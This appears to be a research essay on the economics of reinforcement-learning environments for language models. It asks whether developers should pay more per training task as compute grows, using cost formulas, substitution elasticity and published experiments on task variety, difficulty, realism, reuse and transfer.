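$$\text{gain needed} = \frac{\text{extra price per task}}{\text{compute per task in one run} \times \text{number of runs}}$$

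The table shows how the result changes with the number of tasks and with reuse. Each run has $100 million of compute, and the better tasks cost $800 more.

| Tasks | Compute per task in one run | Gain needed, one run | Gain needed, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 50,000 | $2,000 | 40% | 8% |
| 200,000 | $500 | 160% | 32% |
| 500,000 | $200 | 400% | 80% |

A fixed budget makes the better tasks harder to justify. If the developer has only $110 million and still wants 50,000 tasks, paying $1,000 for each leaves $60 million for compute, which would have to be 67% more productive. The developer could instead buy about 36,700 of the better tasks and keep using $2,000 of compute on each. The compute would then have to be 36% more productive, if having fewer tasks did no harm.

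A 40% gain is plausible. Raising the share of rollout groups that contain both passes and failures from 50% to 70% would give the model 40% more groups to learn from. But a developer can often do this by testing the difficulty of cheap tasks and discarding the unsuitable ones. The extra $800 has to buy something that filtering can't provide, such as a more reliable grader or a more realistic workplace.

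### Are compute and environments complements?

Mechanize's argument assumes that compute and good tasks are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. If a model can learn only so much from each task, extra chips are of little use without more or better tasks. If compute and tasks were perfect substitutes, a developer could always make up for poor tasks with more attempts. More chips would then not make good tasks more valuable, and cheaper compute would lower the price worth paying for them.

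Most cases lie between these extremes. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a standard model where $\sigma$ is constant, the best ratio of spending is

$$\frac{\text{spending on environments}}{\text{spending on compute}} = k\left(\frac{\text{price of environments}}{\text{price of compute}}\right)^{1-\sigma}$$

where $k$ reflects how useful each input is. Suppose a developer spends 10% as much on environments as on compute, and the price of compute halves. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the best ratio rises to 14%. If it is 1, the ratio stays at 10%, and if it is 2, the ratio falls to 5%. There seems to be no published estimate of $\sigma$ for RL.

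Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, provide some evidence that compute and tasks are complements. They used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to test how to divide RL compute among the number of problems in each update, the attempts at each problem and the number of updates. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. They tried up to 2,048, but going far beyond 512 did not help. They argue that this limit is expected when the model and the set of problems stay fixed.

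Before that limit, though, compute spent on repeating tasks can replace many new ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. In one experiment, they kept the total amount of training fixed but repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 times caused overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to the problems it trained on and does worse on new ones.

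Even if compute and tasks are complements, developers could buy more tasks at the same price instead of paying more per task. Mechanize predicts that spending per task will rise in proportion to compute per task, but compute per task depends partly on how many tasks the developer buys. We therefore need evidence on the number, variety and difficulty of tasks to tell whether developers should buy better tasks or more of them.

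### What do experiments show?

#### Variety

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that can generate unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. Every model did better with more environments. Since even one environment could supply endless problems, the improvement must have come from variety.

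Another experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after more than 20,000 chip-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training on the 400 new environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 chip-hours, while continuing with the old problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 chip-hours. The comparison favoured the new environments because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems, but it shows that new kinds of tasks can help far more than extra compute once progress stalls.

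This result only partly supports Mechanize's expectation that developers will move away from tasks that programs generate. Zeng and colleagues put a lot of expert work into each environment, but each additional problem cost almost nothing.

A smaller set of well-chosen problems can also train a model better than a larger one. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. It was also more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better tool use with 85 environments and 2,575 tasks than competing methods achieved with far more of both.

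But adding environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 environments where models act on what they see in images. When they added environments without increasing total compute, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. A model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower on average than models trained on each one separately. When they replaced the images with text, the loss was only 1.3%. They also picked 30 environments that covered many abilities without much overlap or conflict, and training on this subset could outperform training on all 200.

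The different inputs may explain why Zeng and colleagues saw steady gains while Zhu and colleagues didn't. Both results suggest that a developer should pay for environments that models can learn something new from and be wary of buying environments in bulk. All these models were much smaller than frontier models, which might handle a mixture better.

#### Difficulty

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested whether models learn more from harder tasks. They sorted 7,473 school mathematics problems by how often a model solved them, then compared training on different selections, each a tenth of the problems. Every selection used the same number of attempts and training steps. Training on the hardest tenth raised the scores of three models by 34 to 39 percentage points, compared with 3 to 15 points for the easiest tenth.

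With the smallest model, 34% of training steps on the hard problems had both passing and failing attempts, compared with 4% on the easy ones. Most of the compute used on the easy problems was therefore wasted.

However, a random tenth raised scores by 29 to 36 points, only 1 to 5 points less than the hardest tenth. Avoiding problems that are too easy mattered much more than finding the hardest ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. For a weaker model, the easiest problems raised scores by 37 points and the hardest by 40.

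If an environment has adjustable difficulty, developers can change it without buying new tasks. Zeng and colleagues made their problems harder whenever a model solved at least 90% of those at the current level. Training this way worked better than training on a fixed range of difficulty.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because some of the tasks it can't solve at first become learnable later. Including unsolved tasks makes reliability more valuable, since a developer needs to know that those tasks are hard rather than broken.

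#### Realism

There is less direct evidence that realistic simulated workplaces are worth their cost. Microsoft (2026) trained a model in five simulated applications and raised its score on held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. The applications were "deep", meaning each was complete enough to support a chosen set of workflows, even if it had few features. The improvement shows that such environments can help, but measuring how much the detail matters would require training another model with the same compute on simpler copies of the applications.

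### Objections to paying more

#### Environments can be reused

A developer spends compute once but can use a task again for its next model. Reuse makes expensive tasks easier to justify, as the worked budget shows, but also lowers the total bill. If the developer in the example used 2,000 tasks 25 times each instead of 50,000 tasks once, it would pay $2 million for tasks at $1,000 each. Its compute per task would be $50,000, so the better tasks would need to raise productivity by only 1.6%.

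A developer that improves its models quickly may be able to reuse an expensive task for only a few runs, but a developer that also trains smaller models can use its old tasks on them.

#### Models may write tasks cheaply

If models can write good tasks, developers may not need to pay people thousands of dollars for each one. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried using frontier models to build environments, but the models had trouble writing clear instructions, varied problems and reliable graders without human help. *Trust me bro* estimated that engineers take a few days to build a new class of high-quality environment, and that AI might be able to do it mostly on its own in about three years.

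More recent projects have automated much of the work. Microsoft's pipeline builds applications, checks them automatically and confirms that an agent can complete the tasks through the normal user interface. *Agent-World* (2026) describes 1,978 environments with nearly 20,000 tools. Models wrote the tasks, and the developers kept only those that an agent solved in at least two of five attempts.

That last check, that an existing model can solve the task, may make automation harder at the frontier, because the best model available can't easily confirm that a task just beyond its own abilities is possible. Tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as Sudoku, avoid this problem, and so do bugs that a model inserts into working code. Human experts will probably remain most valuable for tasks that do have this problem.

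#### Real users may supply the training

Developers receive millions of real requests and could learn from them instead of paying for invented tasks. Barber and Denain note that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can use customer data to build training tasks.

A real user request is rarely enough for RL on its own. The model has to attempt the task many times from the same starting point, but it can't send a customer's email 16 times to see which version works best. Someone also has to build a grader. Browser Use, which makes software for AI agents to operate web browsers, marked only about 13% of the user tasks it sampled as suitable for environments. Finding a thousand suitable tasks cost around $20, but the company also had to replace the personal data in them. User data can make realistic tasks much cheaper to find, but developers still have to turn those tasks into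 environments.

#### Gains may not transfer

An expensive task is a poor investment if the model improves only at that task. After Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models did better on other mathematics tests but barely improved at coding or science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. In *EnvScaler* (2026), fine-tuning on examples from automatically built environments raised scores by an average of 11.6 points on one tool-use test but 4.3 on another.

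The variety experiments partly answer this, since Zeng and colleagues' puzzles also improved results on coding, mathematics and logic tests. A narrow gain may also be worthwhile to a developer if many customers need the skill. But before paying for hundreds of tasks in a small field, the developer should estimate the revenue from that field.

### How the division of chips affects the value of tasks

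When a developer uses more of its chips to serve customers, it has fewer left for RL. If the developer in the example moves $20 million of compute from RL to serving, compute per task falls to $1,600, and the gain needed to justify the $1,000 tasks rises from 40% to 50%.

However, at a 70% margin after inference compute, $20 million of serving compute produces about $67 million of revenue. The developer might not be able to turn that money into more chips for a year or more, because it has to contract for compute so far ahead, but it could buy better tasks much sooner.

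A chip shortage makes the better tasks easier to justify. If customers are waiting, using $1,600 of compute for training gives up about $5,300 of sales. At that value, the better tasks are worth their price if they make compute just 15% more productive. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, making more attempts at ordinary tasks is cheaper than paying for better ones, as long as the model can still learn from the ordinary tasks.

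More customers also produce more usage data, which shows developers where their models fail and which tasks people care about. The data helps most when a developer has enough RL compute to act on what it learns.

### Would spending on environments follow compute?

The most useful figure would be a developer's spending on environments divided by its spending on RL compute, measured over several years. If Mechanize is right, the ratio should stay roughly constant as compute grows. Developers don't publish it, but some other figures give clues:

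- **Total spending.** OpenAI's 2025 plan for experts and environments implies growth of about 1.5 times a year until 2030. Its total compute budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Across the industry, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The OpenAI plan therefore doesn't suggest that environment spending will keep up, although the company may have raised it since.
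- **Price per task.** If total spending keeps up with compute but prices stay between $200 and $2,000, developers are buying more tasks, not better ones. A rise in the usual price to several thousand dollars would be much stronger evidence for Mechanize's prediction.
- **Compute per task.** Technical reports that give the number of tasks, attempts and tokens, along with the cost of RL, allow a direct check. If compute per task stays near Xiaomi's $55, developers have little reason to pay thousands of dollars for a typical task.
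- **Suppliers' revenue from environments.** Mercor's total revenue was growing at least as fast as developers' compute in 2026. Separate figures for environments would show whether developers are buying more of them or just more human labour.

Developers could also spend less on suppliers while investing more in environments, by building more of them in-house or having models write the tasks. Using models moves much of the cost into R&D compute.
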